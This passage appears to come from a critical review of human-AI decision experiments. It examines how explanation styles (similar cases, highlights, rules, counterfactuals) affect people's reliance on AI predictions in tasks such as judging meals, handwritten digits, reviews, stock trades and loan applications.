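Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reversals come from people's reluctance to think harder than they must. In the proxy task, participants had to study the explanations to answer properly, so they preferred the examples, which were less demanding. In the actual task, they could skip an explanation and accept the recommendation. They may have done this more often with the ingredient lists because the lists took more work, and they may also have believed that an AI with more demanding explanations was more competent. On this account, thinking aloud made people engage with the explanations again, so their preferences resembled those in the proxy task.

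The account fits the finding that people who had to examine the explanations accepted wrong ingredients about as often as wrong examples. If mistakes were simply harder to see in a list, these people should have accepted wrong ingredients more often. But Buçinca and colleagues report mental demand only for the proxy task, where ratings averaged 2.94 for ingredients and 2.79 for examples on a scale from 1 to 5. This small difference is weak support for an explanation of what other people did in another task.

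The think-aloud study is also weak support, because its participants were graduate students in a laboratory, who differ from online workers in many ways besides speaking aloud. The difference in preferences between the two groups probably isn't due to luck. If the students had shared the online group's preferences, the chance of eight or more of the 11 choosing examples would have been only about 2%. The students also seem to have used the two styles of explanation differently. One looked at a cake, judged it fatty, and then checked the similar plates and the recommendation. Another, given an ingredient list for the same cake, started with the listed nuts and cream cheese and concluded that the AI was right.

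Many of the 11 said that errors were easier to spot with examples, yet participants agreed with wrong recommendations more often with examples than with ingredients, the opposite of the online result. Perhaps a list of ingredients exposes mistakes better than photographs once people read it. The account can accommodate this result, but it could have accommodated the opposite one equally well.

Later experiments tested the account by changing how much people had to think. In the 2021 follow-up, 199 people chose which ingredient to remove from a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. The AI suggested an ingredient and listed the ones it had recognized. When its suggestion was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.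 When the AI was wrong, people who saw them immediately followed the suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the others. They removed the correct ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the others and 49% for people with no AI. The extra steps therefore restored a little under half of the accuracy people had lost by using the AI.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people decide whether to engage by weighing effort against benefit. Participants followed wrong predictions more often when explanations were harder to understand, and less often when a correct answer earned a bonus. When the task was hard, explanations reduced overreliance compared with predictions alone, presumably because checking the explanation was easier than solving the problem. These results are better evidence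 for the account than the meal ratings, because the experimenters varied effort and reward directly.

People may engage only superficially with an AI's advice even when they decide before seeing it. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), participants who made a choice and then saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but learned nothing. Participants learned when they received only an explanation and had to work out the decision from it.

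Effort can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues had everyone think aloud while using the AI, yet with LIME weights, participants were less accurate on the cases it got wrong than they had been without its help. With similar cases as explanations, they were about as accurate on those cases as without the AI. Over all cases, accuracy at judging people's incomes was 71% with similar cases and 61% with weights, and accuracy at judging their professions was 71% and 64%. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases. Chen and colleagues caution that the sample was small, but their observations suggest that the content of the examples mattered. Each example showed both the model's prediction and the correct label, so participants could see when the model had failed on similar cases. The four plates in the fat experiment didn't show such failures.

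### An ingredient list without a rule

Like the word lists in the review experiment, the ingredient lists leave out the rule, so they don't really fit Cau and colleagues' definition of a deductive explanation. That some participants found them more demanding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the scheme, in which deductive explanations leave the least to infer.

Suppose ingredient *i* supplies a share *w*ᵢ of the nutrients on the plate, and a fraction *f*ᵢ of its nutrients is fat. The plate reaches the threshold *T* if

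Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ ≥ *T*

The list names the ingredients but doesn't give each one's fat fraction or its share of the plate's nutrients. For example, a plate might hold cake, cream cheese and nuts, with made-up fat fractions of 20%, 80% and 60%. If the cake supplies 90% of the nutrients and the other two supply 5% each, the plate is 25% fat. If the cake supplies 60% and the others 20% each, it is 40% fat. With a threshold of 30%, the same list is compatible with either answer.

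One think-aloud participant said of the ingredient lists that "you can see what it's detecting but not why". Another had to use her own experience of food to judge what was fatty. Both styles therefore left people to work out the rule themselves, which Cau and colleagues associate with inductive explanations. The experiment compared photographs of whole meals with lists of ingredient names. A list that also gave each ingredient's share of the meal and fat content might have produced a different result.

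## Recognising handwritten digits and judging restaurant reviews

The meal experiment used a simulated AI and did not include highlights. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau and colleagues compared each of the three explanation styles with giving no explanation, using two neural networks that made their own mistakes. One network recognised handwritten digits, and the other sorted reviews from Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses such as restaurants, into good, average and bad.

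Cau and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, leaving 659 participants for digits and 665 for reviews. Each participant saw one digit or review, the network's prediction and at most one explanation, and then gave an answer. Since everyone made only one decision, nobody could learn from experience how often the network was wrong.

### Choosing the items and explaining them

In ordinary testing, the digit network was about 99% accurate and the review network about 78%. For the experiments, Cau and colleagues chose items so that half the predictions were wrong. They also varied how hard the items were for people and how certain the network was.

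To find hard items, they first asked 30 people to label 70 digits and 30 people to label 70 reviews. A digit counted as hard if at most 40% of these people got it right, and a review if at most 37% did. Everything else counted as easy.

To measure certainty, they ran the network 100 times on each item, each time switching off a random quarter of the signals in some of its layers. If the network is certain, its answers hardly change from run to run. Let *p*ₖ be the probability the network gives to category *k*, averaged over the runs. Its uncertainty is the entropy

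*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

If a network's predictions for a handwritten digit average 99% for 7 and 1% for 1, their entropy is 0.06, while an even split between 4 and 9 gives 0.69. Entropy measures how stable a prediction is rather than whether it is correct, so a network can be certain of a wrong answer.

Difficulty, certainty and correctness each had two levels, giving eight combinations. Cau and colleagues chose one digit and one review for each combination in each of the three explanation styles, for a total of 24 digits and 24 reviews.

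The inductive explanation was three training cases from the predicted category. A twin retriever of the kind Keane and colleagues describe found them by comparing what had influenced the network. The abductive explanation was a Grad-CAM heat map for digits and, for reviews, words highlighted by LIME. The deductive explanation for reviews consisted of lists of LIME's weighted words.

For digits, the deductive explanation was a sentence generated by a second neural network. Cau and colleagues composed three descriptions of each digit, such as "it has a ring-like shape" for a zero, and trained the second network to produce suitable ones from signals computed by the first. For one image of a 1, it produced "it is represented as a straight line". The sentences matched the first network's predictions 99.95% of the time, but this is weak evidence of fidelity, because a stock description of a 1 fits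 any image that the first network classifies as a 1. If that network classifies a 7 as a 1, the reader will probably see a sentence about a straight line. She can compare the sentence with the image but can't learn from it why the network made the mistake.

### Odds and log-odds

Cau and colleagues report their results in *log-odds*. If the probability of an event is *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and a probability of 80% means odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39. The statistical model, a logistic regression, adds up effects on this scale:

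log-odds of agreement = *b*₀ + *b*₁(easy item) + *b*₂(right prediction) + *b*₃(certain network) + *s* + *t*(certain network)

Each bracket is 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise. Each style has its own *s* and *t*, and both are 0 for people who saw no explanation. A style's effect is therefore *s* when the network is uncertain and *s* + *t* when it is certain. A second model of the same form describes the log-odds of a correct answer.

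Adding *b* to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^*b*, which is called the *odds ratio*. For similar cases in the digit experiment, *s* was 1.296 and *t* was 0.045. When the network was certain, similar cases therefore raised the log-odds of agreement by 1.34 and multiplied the odds by 3.8. This would raise a person's chance of agreeing from 50% to 79%, or from 90% to 97%, so it doesn't mean that people agreed 3.8 times as often.

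The table gives each style's effect on agreement compared with no explanation, with odds ratios in brackets. Results in bold are statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Explanation | Digits, network certain | Digits, network uncertain | Reviews, network certain | Reviews, network uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | **+1.34 (3.8)** | **+1.30 (3.7)** | +0.10 (1.1) | **+1.04 (2.8)** |
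| Heat map or highlighted words | **−1.23 (0.29)** | **+1.66 (5.3)** | **−0.90 (0.41)** | **+1.62 (5.1)** |
| Sentence or word lists | −0.02 (0.98) | +0.36 (1.4) | −0.01 (0.99) | **+1.00 (2.7)** |

### Digits

Similar cases made people agree more with the digit network, regardless of how certain it was. Heat maps made them agree more with uncertain predictions and less with certain ones. If half of the participants would agree without an explanation, the odds ratios imply that, when the network was certain, 79% would agree after seeing similar cases and 23% after seeing a heat map. When it was uncertain, 84% would agree after seeing a heat map. Cau and colleagues note that this is not what interface designers expect of explanations, and leave the cause to further research.

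When the network was certain, more agreement with it did not mean more correct answers. Explanations using similar cases lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.52 (an odds ratio of 0.22), and those using sentences lowered them by 1.17 (0.31). Heat maps made no significant difference. When the network was uncertain, no explanation style had a significant effect on correct answers after correction for multiple comparisons.

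The harm from similar cases came from predictions that were certain but wrong. For these predictions, showing similar cases lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 2.09 compared with no explanation, which multiplies the odds by 0.12. If 60% of people would have answered correctly without an explanation, only 16% would have done so with similar cases. The log-odds were 3.63 lower with similar cases than with heat maps. This puts heat maps about 1.5 above no explanation, so they may have helped people resist these errors, but Cau and colleagues don't report that difference as significant.

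A drop from 60% to 16% would be a large loss, but it would affect few cases in ordinary use. The digit network is wrong on about one image in a hundred, so even if it were certain about all of its errors, a loss of 44 percentage points on them would lower overall accuracy by less than half a point. A slightly higher rate of agreement with its correct predictions would offset that. The result matters more when a model is often wrong or when a single error has serious consequences.

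Sentences lowered people's performance when the network was certain of its prediction, but puzzlingly didn't change how often people agreed with it. People may have followed more wrong predictions and fewer right ones. Since there are ten digits, they may also have rejected a wrong prediction and chosen another wrong digit. The published figures don't show which of these happened. Cau and colleagues also suspect that sentences help less than pictures when the task is to read an image.

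### Reviews

With reviews, the style of explanation had no significant effect on task performance. One reason may be that people followed wrong predictions about as often as right ones. The odds of agreeing with a right prediction were 14.7 times the odds of agreeing with a wrong one in the digit experiment, but 0.97 times for reviews. Because half of the predictions were wrong, agreeing more often with right and wrong predictions alike gains roughly as many correct answers as it loses. At the network's usual accuracy of 78%, the same increase in agreement should improve decisions.

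The figures for reviews don't support the abstract's claim that similar cases were the most persuasive style in both experiments, "even when the AI was incorrect". When the network was certain, similar cases hardly changed agreement (+0.10). When it was uncertain, highlighted words raised agreement more than similar cases did (1.62 against 1.04), though the difference was not significant. Heat maps also had a larger effect than similar cases on uncertain predictions about digits. Similar cases were clearly the most persuasive only for digits on which the network was certain. A safer summary is that they never significantly lowered agreement, whereas highlights sometimes did.

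In both experiments, highlights persuaded people when the network was uncertain and dissuaded them when it was certain, but this odd pattern arose differently in each. The next table compares all groups with people who saw an uncertain prediction and no explanation.

| Explanation | Digits, uncertain | Digits, certain | Reviews, uncertain | Reviews, certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.28 | 0 | +2.21 |
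| Similar cases | +1.30 | +1.62 | +1.04 | +2.31 |
| Heat map or highlighted words | +1.66 | −0.95 | +1.62 | +1.31 |
| Sentence or word lists | +0.36 | +0.26 | +1.00 | +2.19 |

With digits, people who saw heat maps agreed with uncertain predictions much more often than with certain ones. With reviews, people who saw highlighted words agreed with both about equally often, while people who saw no explanation agreed much more often with the certain ones. Highlights appear to dissuade people from following the certain predictions about reviews mainly because people who saw no explanation agreed with those predictions so readily.

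That group's odds of agreement were nine times as high when the network was certain, although the screen did not show how certain it was. The difference must have come from the reviews and the predictions attached to them. Perhaps the network is certain about reviews with obviously warm or angry wording, and readers judge these the same way the network classifies them, even when the writer's star rating differs.

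### What participants thought of the network and of themselves

Cau and colleagues asked everyone who saw an explanation whether the AI was "very confident" or "not very confident" about its prediction. Participants recognized only 22.2% of the uncertain predictions about digits as uncertain, and 21.7% of those about reviews. When the AI was certain, they recognized this for 84.3% of digit predictions and 85.8% of review predictions, but mostly because they called most predictions confident. For digits, they answered "very confident" for 84% of certain predictions and 78% of uncertain ones. None of the explanations was designed to show how certain the model was, and they conveyed very little about it. Cau and colleagues recommend that interfaces display the model's uncertainty separately, which seems right on this evidence.

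Most participants were also confident in their answers. Only 34.5% of those given a hard digit and 14.0% of those given a hard review said they were not very confident. Among the confident participants, 92 of 215 were wrong about hard digits and 211 of 284 about hard reviews, which Cau and colleagues call overconfidence.

The digit figures support that, but the review figures are harder to interpret. The "correct" answer for a review comes from the writer's star rating, with one or two stars counted as bad, three as average, and four or five as good. A reader can understand a review perfectly and still misjudge its star rating. If all 30 people in the preliminary study had called a three-star review good, it would have counted as hard, or in the paper's terms as having high *user uncertainty*, although none of them was in doubt. Reviews were also classed as hard because most people had already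 got them wrong, so it is unsurprising that most of the confident participants got them wrong too.

Participants also ranked the item, the prediction and the explanation by how much each had helped them decide. The digit or review came first in every comparison. For digits, the prediction came second when it was right, and the explanation came second when the prediction was wrong. Cau and colleagues suggest that explanations therefore help people avoid overreliance. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because someone who has just rejected a prediction is unlikely to say that it helped. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with their finding that similar cases led people to make errors.

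### One item in each condition

The main weakness of both experiments is that each explanation style was tested on different items. Cau and colleagues had described in 2020 how to present the same instance in all three styles, but in the digit experiment, people who saw similar cases judged one set of eight digits, those who saw heat maps judged another eight, and those who saw sentences judged a third set. Any difference in results between two styles may therefore be due to the items.

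For predictions that were certain and wrong, each explanation style had only two digits, one easy and one hard. Suppose one group gets a 7 that looks so much like a 1 that 60% of people accept the wrong answer, and another group gets a plain 5 that only 10% would accept as a 3. If everyone who rejects the prediction answers correctly, the groups will be right 40% and 90% of the time. The digits alone would then produce a difference of 2.60 in log-odds, more than the 2.09 by which similar cases lowered performance. Cau and colleagues balanced the digits for difficulty, but "easy" covered digits from just over 40% correct to 100%.

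More participants would not solve this problem. About 20 people saw each digit with its explanation, and having 200 do so would only give a more precise estimate of how people respond to that digit. The significance tests show that the groups' answers differ by more than chance differences between people would produce, but they don't allow for chance differences between digits.

Cau and colleagues assigned the people who saw no explanation items from all three sets, so someone with the raw data could compare each digit's results with and without its explanation as a partial check. But only seven or eight people in the group without explanations saw each digit, so the comparison would be rough. The published comparison is between the two digits shown with similar cases and all six digits on which the network was certain and wrong.

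The regression for agreement cannot test the claim that similar cases persuade people *regardless* of whether the network is right. It includes the correctness of the prediction but no interaction between correctness and style, so it assumes that each style has the same effect on right and wrong predictions. The separate analysis of certain predictions about digits does show that the drop in performance with similar cases came from wrong predictions, but there is no equivalent finding for reviews.

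Cau and colleagues suggest choosing the explanation style according to whether a designer wants users to follow the AI, for instance by using similar cases to persuade them and highlights to make them hesitate. With only one item per condition, the evidence is too weak to support this advice. The result for similar cases and digits is more credible than the others because other experiments support it.

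### Errors that look less wrong

In 2021, Kenny, Ford, Quinn and Keane published experiments in which people judged whether a network had classified handwritten digits correctly. Some saw three similar training images, and others saw no explanation. Ford and Keane (2022) report in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* that people who saw these images considered the network's errors less incorrect, but still recognised them as errors. The images had no such effect on judgements of correct classifications.

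*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same shift in two related experiments with 349 participants. In both, people who saw similar images perceived the network's errors as more correct. People also trusted the network less and considered it less reasonable as its error rate rose above 4%.

Cau and colleagues say that their results confirm those of Kenny and colleagues. The effects are in the same direction, but considering an error less incorrect while still recognising it is very different from following a wrong prediction. The difference may come from the digits, as half of those in Cau and colleagues' experiment were ones that most people misread. If someone already half believes that a scrawl is a 1, a small influence may change her answer, while the same influence would only make her judge an obvious error less harshly. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but nobody has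 tested it.

Ford and Keane's experiment shows that familiarity makes a large difference. They asked 96 English speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland to judge classifications of ordinary digits and of digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants presumably couldn't read. Participants first saw a standard image of each symbol. They then judged 42 classifications, each shown with three similar images. Eighteen of the classifications were wrong.

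| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications recognized as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors recognized as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of errors (1 = clearly wrong, 5 = clearly right) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average time spent on errors | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

People who don't know how much a symbol can vary can't tell whether an odd-looking one is a sloppy version of the predicted digit or a different digit. They can't learn to distinguish the predicted digit from others by seeing three images of it. Participants nevertheless rated the explanations of Kannada errors as fairly helpful, at 3.71 out of 5, slightly above the 3.49 they gave for errors on familiar digits. Everyone in this experiment saw similar images, so the results can't show whether the images made errors harder to spot or just didn't help.

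### Why similar meals exposed errors and similar digits hid them

The meal experiment seems to contradict these findings. Its participants followed 37% of the wrong recommendations when they saw similar plates and 52% when they saw ingredient lists. The results conflict partly because the comparison groups differed. The harm with digits was measured against giving no explanation, while Buçinca and colleagues compared similar plates with another explanation.

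This doesn't remove the conflict, because Cau and colleagues also compared similar cases with a deductive explanation. For digits on which the network was certain, the log-odds of agreement were 1.37 higher with similar cases than with sentences. For wrong recommendations about meals, the percentages above imply log-odds 0.61 lower with similar plates than with ingredient lists. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the one for digits includes both right and wrong predictions, but the differences are in opposite directions. Neither experiment was designed to explain why, so any explanation is conjecture, though some are better supported than others.

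Practice may explain the difference between the meal and digit experiments. In the meal experiment, the AI's first error came on the fourth of 24 plates, so a person who noticed it had 20 more chances to be careful, while people who judged one digit had no more. This is plausible because trust fell at higher error rates in *Play MNIST For Me!*. But practice doesn't explain why similar plates did better than ingredient lists, since the same people saw both and practice should make them warier with every style of explanation.

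The deductive explanations also differed between meals and digits. With meals, an ingredient list could contain a mistake that participants had to read carefully to catch. With digits, a sentence such as "it is represented as a straight line" is short, and a reader can compare it with the handwritten digit at once. Similar cases may have looked good with meals and bad with digits partly because they were compared with a different kind of deductive explanation in each task.

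A third conjecture, with more evidence behind it, is that similar cases expose an error when the wrong category looks different from the item, and hide it when the two look alike. In both experiments, the cases shown supported the prediction. With meals, the AI's mistake was usually to misidentify the food. In one simulated error, it took apples and beets for avocados and bacon. Photographs of avocados and bacon would hardly resemble that plate, so anybody who knows the foods could see the mismatch. With digits, the retriever searched 60,000 training images for those that the network treated as most similar to the handwritten digit. If the network has misread a 7 as a 1, there are thousands of 1s to choose from, and the closest may well have the same slant and the same flag at the top, so a better retriever will make the mistake look more convincing.

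Ford and Keane's results fit this conjecture. The Kannada digits were no more alike than the familiar ones on the image-similarity measure used to match them, but people who don't know a script can't see which differences matter. The wrong category looks right to them more often, and they missed more errors.

The best support comes from an experiment on bird identification. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked non-experts to accept or reject a network's identification of a bird as one of 200 species, many of which look alike. In an earlier study cited in the paper, people who saw only examples of the predicted species accepted 81.5% of the wrong identifications. Nguyen and colleagues instead showed one example from each of the five species the network ranked most likely. A user could then see, for example, that the bird looked like a Caspian tern but even more like an elegant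 tern.

In their study of 60 people, accuracy was 54.55% with five examples of the predicted species and 64.58% with one example from each of five species. Both sets had five pictures, so the improvement can't come from seeing more of them. The lower accuracy is only slightly better than a coin toss, and even at the higher one, more than a third of the judgements were wrong. The benefit might be smaller for ordinary digits, because people already know what those look like, whereas lay people depend on the pictures to learn what a species looks like.

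Nguyen and colleagues also gave the mixed examples to a second network, trained to detect whether two pictures show the same species. For each of the ten likeliest species, a program multiplied the first network's probability by the second network's score for the nearest example, then chose the species with the highest product. This raised the accuracy of their best bird classifier from 85.83% to 88.59%. Examples from rival categories therefore contain usable information about whether a prediction is right, regardless of how people reason about them. Cau and colleagues' participants saw no examples from rival categories, so a person who wondered whether the scrawl was a 7 could compare it only with three 1s.

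## Trading stocks and approving loans

People can compare a handwritten digit with three others at a glance, but a table of numbers means little to someone who doesn't know what they measure. In the other experiment Cau and colleagues published in 2023, people with little or no trading experience decided whether to buy or sell shares. Two later experiments used loan applications and also tested counterfactual explanations.

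### Buying and selling shares

Cau and colleagues analysed 734 decisions by 184 people. About half had never traded shares, and the rest had only a little experience. Each person made four decisions, two about buying and two about selling, and earned a bonus of 50 pence for every correct one. The screen showed a chart of the share's past price and five indicators, such as a measure of how much the price had been fluctuating. It also showed a random forest's prediction of whether the price would rise or fall over the next week, with a confidence percentage. The forests, one for each of four shares, were about 71% accurate on test data.

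Each participant made one decision without an explanation and one with each style of explanation. The inductive explanation was a table of three similar past days. The abductive explanation coloured the indicators by SHAP value, with red for a push towards a price rise and blue for a push towards a fall. The deductive explanation was a CHIRPS rule. Unlike in the digit experiment, where each style had its own digits, Cau and colleagues paired styles with trading days at random, so differences between the styles are less likely to come from the days themselves.

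Half of the predictions were wrong, both when AI confidence was low (12% to 55%) and when it was high (75% to 90%). The percentages on the screen were therefore misleading, since a participant who saw a confidence of 85% could not know that high-confidence predictions were right only half the time.

The analysis used a logistic regression like the one for digits, with low confidence and no explanation as the baseline. The last column of the table shows sums of the coefficients. For example, the value for coloured weights with a confident AI is −0.03, the sum of the coefficients for weights (−0.572), high confidence (−0.625) and their interaction (+1.168). The approximate percentages also come from the coefficients.

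| Explanation | Correct decisions, AI unsure | Correct decisions, AI confident | Log-odds, AI confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | about 38% | −0.63 |
| Similar days | about 48% | 43.0% | −0.42 |
| Coloured weights | about 39% | 52.5% | −0.03 |
| Rule | about 41% | 50.5% | −0.11 |

When the AI was confident, explanations that used weights or rules brought people's accuracy back to about 50%, the level of a coin toss. People were about as accurate when the AI was unsure and gave no explanation. If the two confidence levels count equally, every row of the table averages 45% or 46%, so overall no style of explanation made people's decisions noticeably better than having no explanation.

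The statistically significant results are about the change between the two columns of percentages. Performance rose with AI confidence for people who saw weights or a rule, and fell for people who saw no explanation. Cau and colleagues also report support for their prediction that weights and rules would beat similar days when the AI was confident, but their regression doesn't compare those styles directly. Each percentage for a confident AI comes from about 92 decisions, so chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 43.0% and 52.5% about one time in five.

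#### The claim of appropriate trust

Cau and colleagues conclude that weights and rules are "suitable for evoking appropriate trust in a confident AI". This claim depends on how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. When a confident AI was right, people agreed with it 46.1% of the time with weights and 54.9% with rules. These two figures and the regression for agreement determine the rates for all other conditions.

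| Explanation | AI confident and right | AI confident and wrong | AI unsure and right | AI unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 63% | 46% | 37% |
| Similar days | 39% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Coloured weights | 46% | 41% | 33% | 52% |
| Rule | 55% | 54% | 39% | 55% |

People who saw a rule followed confident predictions equally often whether the predictions were right or wrong, so the rule increased agreement without producing appropriate trust. The claim of appropriate trust has more support for weights. People who saw weights followed far fewer of the wrong confident predictions than people who had no explanation, and more of the right ones (46% against 41%). However, the difference between 46% and 41% is too small to mean much, because each figure comes from about 46 decisions, and people who saw weights still rejected right predictions more often than they accepted them.

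The improvement looks large mainly because people without an explanation did so badly. They followed 63% of the wrong confident predictions but only 39% of the right ones. Perhaps the price charts on those days misled both the forest and the participants. When the AI was unsure, the pattern reversed, and people who saw weights followed wrong predictions much more often than right ones. This would be unlikely if weights really helped people tell good advice from bad.

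Cau and colleagues recommend showing explanations when the AI is confident and hiding them when it isn't. The figures fit this advice, but always following the AI when it is confident may be a simpler remedy. Outside the experiment, confident predictions should be right much more than half the time. If they were right 80% of the time and people agreed with them at the rates in the table, 53% of decisions would be correct with a rule, 49% with weights, 40% with similar days and 39% with no explanation. Someone who always followed the predictions would be right 80% of the time. These novices' bigger problem was rejecting good advice, and no explanation came close to solving it.

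Participants also ranked what had helped them decide, and they put the explanation last at both levels of confidence. Cau and colleagues suggest that similar days helped least because readers had to interpret the same unfamiliar indicators several times. They expected examples to work better with images, which are easier to compare. In the digit experiment, though, similar cases led people to accept confident mistakes.

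### What a counterfactual shows

Ideally, a counterfactual is the closest input that gets a different prediction. For the refused loan applicant, whose profile was (1,0,0), one counterfactual is (1,0,1), the same person with low debt. Only debt differs, so the reader can infer that debt decides the outcome for someone with this income and record.

None of the three styles supports this inference, because the similar refusals, the feature weights and the rule don't show whether fixing one fault would be enough. A counterfactual also distinguishes this lender from the stricter one that requires all three advantages. The stricter lender's nearest approved profile is (1,1,1), so the applicant would see that she has to change two things.

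A loan officer can also use a counterfactual to see which fact to question. Suppose the model refuses an applicant with $20,100 of debt and would approve her with $19,900. Being close to the threshold doesn't make the refusal wrong, but the officer may doubt that owing $200 less would make her any safer, and then look harder at the rest of the file.

Readers can also infer too much from a counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses an applicant whom an automated system refuses because of her account balance. She will use the counterfactual to work out what to do, but her conclusion may be wrong because it depends on two properties that a complex model may lack. Roughly, *monotonicity* means that raising the balance further won't bring the refusal back, and *stability* means that a small difference elsewhere in the application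 won't undo the approval. If a model approved balances from $2,000 to $2,400 but refused $2,500, a counterfactual at $2,200 would be accurate, but an applicant who saved $2,500 to be safe would be refused again.

One remedy is to give a range of values that would change the prediction. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared such ranges with single-value counterfactuals, feature weights and no explanation. It also presented each explanation as sentences, a table or a picture, to separate the effect of the format from that of the type of explanation. The experiment did not confirm earlier findings that single-value counterfactuals improved users' understanding and trust.

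### Eight loan applications

The largest comparison of counterfactuals with the three styles comes from Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*. They divided 288 people into six groups. One group decided without an AI, and another saw only the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy on test data (83%). The other four groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation:

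- three similar past applications, with the AI's prediction for each
- a bar chart of SHAP values
- an Anchors rule, with its precision and coverage
- three counterfactuals

Each application listed eleven facts about the applicant. Participants practised on eight applications, learning the right answer after each one, and then judged eight more without feedback. Everyone judged the same applications, so the groups differed only in the help they got. The AI was right on five of the final eight.

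Cau and Spano expected feature weights to produce the most accurate decisions. Compared with having no AI, weights raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.34 (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals raised them by 0.39 (p = 0.015). Neither result met the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They also found no significant differences in accuracy when they compared the groups in pairs, so the experiment does not show that any explanation was better than the prediction alone. The abstract's claim that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy" is stronger than these results support.

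AI confidence had a much clearer effect. When confidence was high, the odds that people would follow the prediction were 3.4 times as high. The decisions also felt easier, by 0.41 points on the seven-point scale Cau and Spano used to measure *cognitive load*, the mental effort a task takes. The next table averages their figures for the individual applications. These figures appear to describe the 240 people who saw the AI's predictions.

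| The AI's prediction | Applications | People who followed it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% | 57% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 79% | 21% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 72% | 28% |

Over all eight applications, 52% of decisions were correct. Always following the AI would have given 62.5%. As with the shares, people rejected much of the right advice and accepted most of the wrong advice. On average, they agreed with 69% of right predictions and 77% of wrong ones. Comparing the two rates is unfair to them, because the AI was confident about a larger share of its wrong predictions, but even among the unsure predictions they were more likely to follow the wrong one.

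#### Counterfactuals and the AI's mistakes

In an analysis that Cau and Spano added after testing their hypotheses, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong, but by only 0.03 (0.87 − 0.84) when it was right. An increase of 0.87 multiplies the odds by 2.4, so if 20% of people would otherwise have decided correctly, 37% would do so with counterfactuals.

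Cau and Spano also report that counterfactuals increased reliance on the AI when its predictions were right, with a coefficient of +0.98. This is probably the same finding in another form. With only two possible decisions, rejecting a wrong prediction means deciding correctly. The coefficient is the difference between the effect on right predictions and the effect on wrong ones, so it can be large if people rejected more of the wrong predictions, even if they followed no more of the right ones. The accuracy figures suggest that this is what happened.

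If the result holds up, it is the kind of help an explanation should give. But it rests on only three wrong predictions, it came from one of many comparisons, and the reference group had no AI. The benefit in ordinary use would also be modest. A model with 83% accuracy is wrong in 17 of 100 cases, so raising correct decisions from 20% to 37% in those 17 cases would improve overall decision accuracy by about three percentage points.

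The comparison with similar cases makes the finding more believable. Both displays were tables of three applications that highlighted the values differing from the applicant's. The similar applications had no measurable effect on accuracy, cognitive load or reliance, so layout can't explain the difference. They were real applications and could all have the same prediction as the applicant's, while every counterfactual had the opposite prediction. Showing cases with a different outcome also helped in the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, where people caught more mistakes when they saw examples from rival categories.

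Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature weights. One person said that the counterfactuals changed many attributes, but that working through the scenarios helped show which ones mattered. Cau and Spano's program chose three different counterfactuals to give a fuller picture of the model, but this variety may make it harder to see the single change that would be enough to change the prediction. However, relative to the other groups, people who saw counterfactuals reported lower cognitive load for right predictions than for wrong ones, so an explanation that people rate as hard to understand doesn't necessarily make every decision feel harder.

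The experiment also tested whether explanations work better for people who enjoy thinking, a trait called *need for cognition*. If explanations fail mainly because people avoid effort, as Buçinca and colleagues suspected after the meal experiment, people with more of this trait should benefit more. Cau and Spano split participants into two groups by their answers to a six-item questionnaire and found no difference between them in accuracy or cognitive load. Most participants had little experience of the task, and enjoying mental effort may not help much when people lack the knowledge to judge a loan.

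### Deciding before and after the explanation

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, measured how an explanation changed a person's decision. Their 179 participants judged four loan applications from a Dutch financial institution. For each one, they saw the AI's prediction and accepted or rejected the application. They then saw an explanation and could change their decision. The explanations were LIME weights for one group, Anchors rules for another and counterfactuals for a third. Two of the four predictions were wrong, so a person who always followed the AI would get two decisions right.

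The researchers told some people that the AI was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate, but everyone had the same model, and its real accuracy was 85%. The next table combines the two groups. Satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct before, out of 4 | Correct after | Gain | p-value of the gain | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.13 | 2.33 | +0.20 | 0.096 | 3.5 |
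| Rules | 2.33 | 2.38 | +0.05 | 0.689 | 3.7 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.07 | 2.38 | +0.31 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

Only counterfactuals significantly improved people's performance, but people liked them least. People were most satisfied with rules and found them simplest, but rules hardly changed their performance. Chae and colleagues conclude that satisfaction may be unrelated to how well an explanation works, which agrees with the results for meals.

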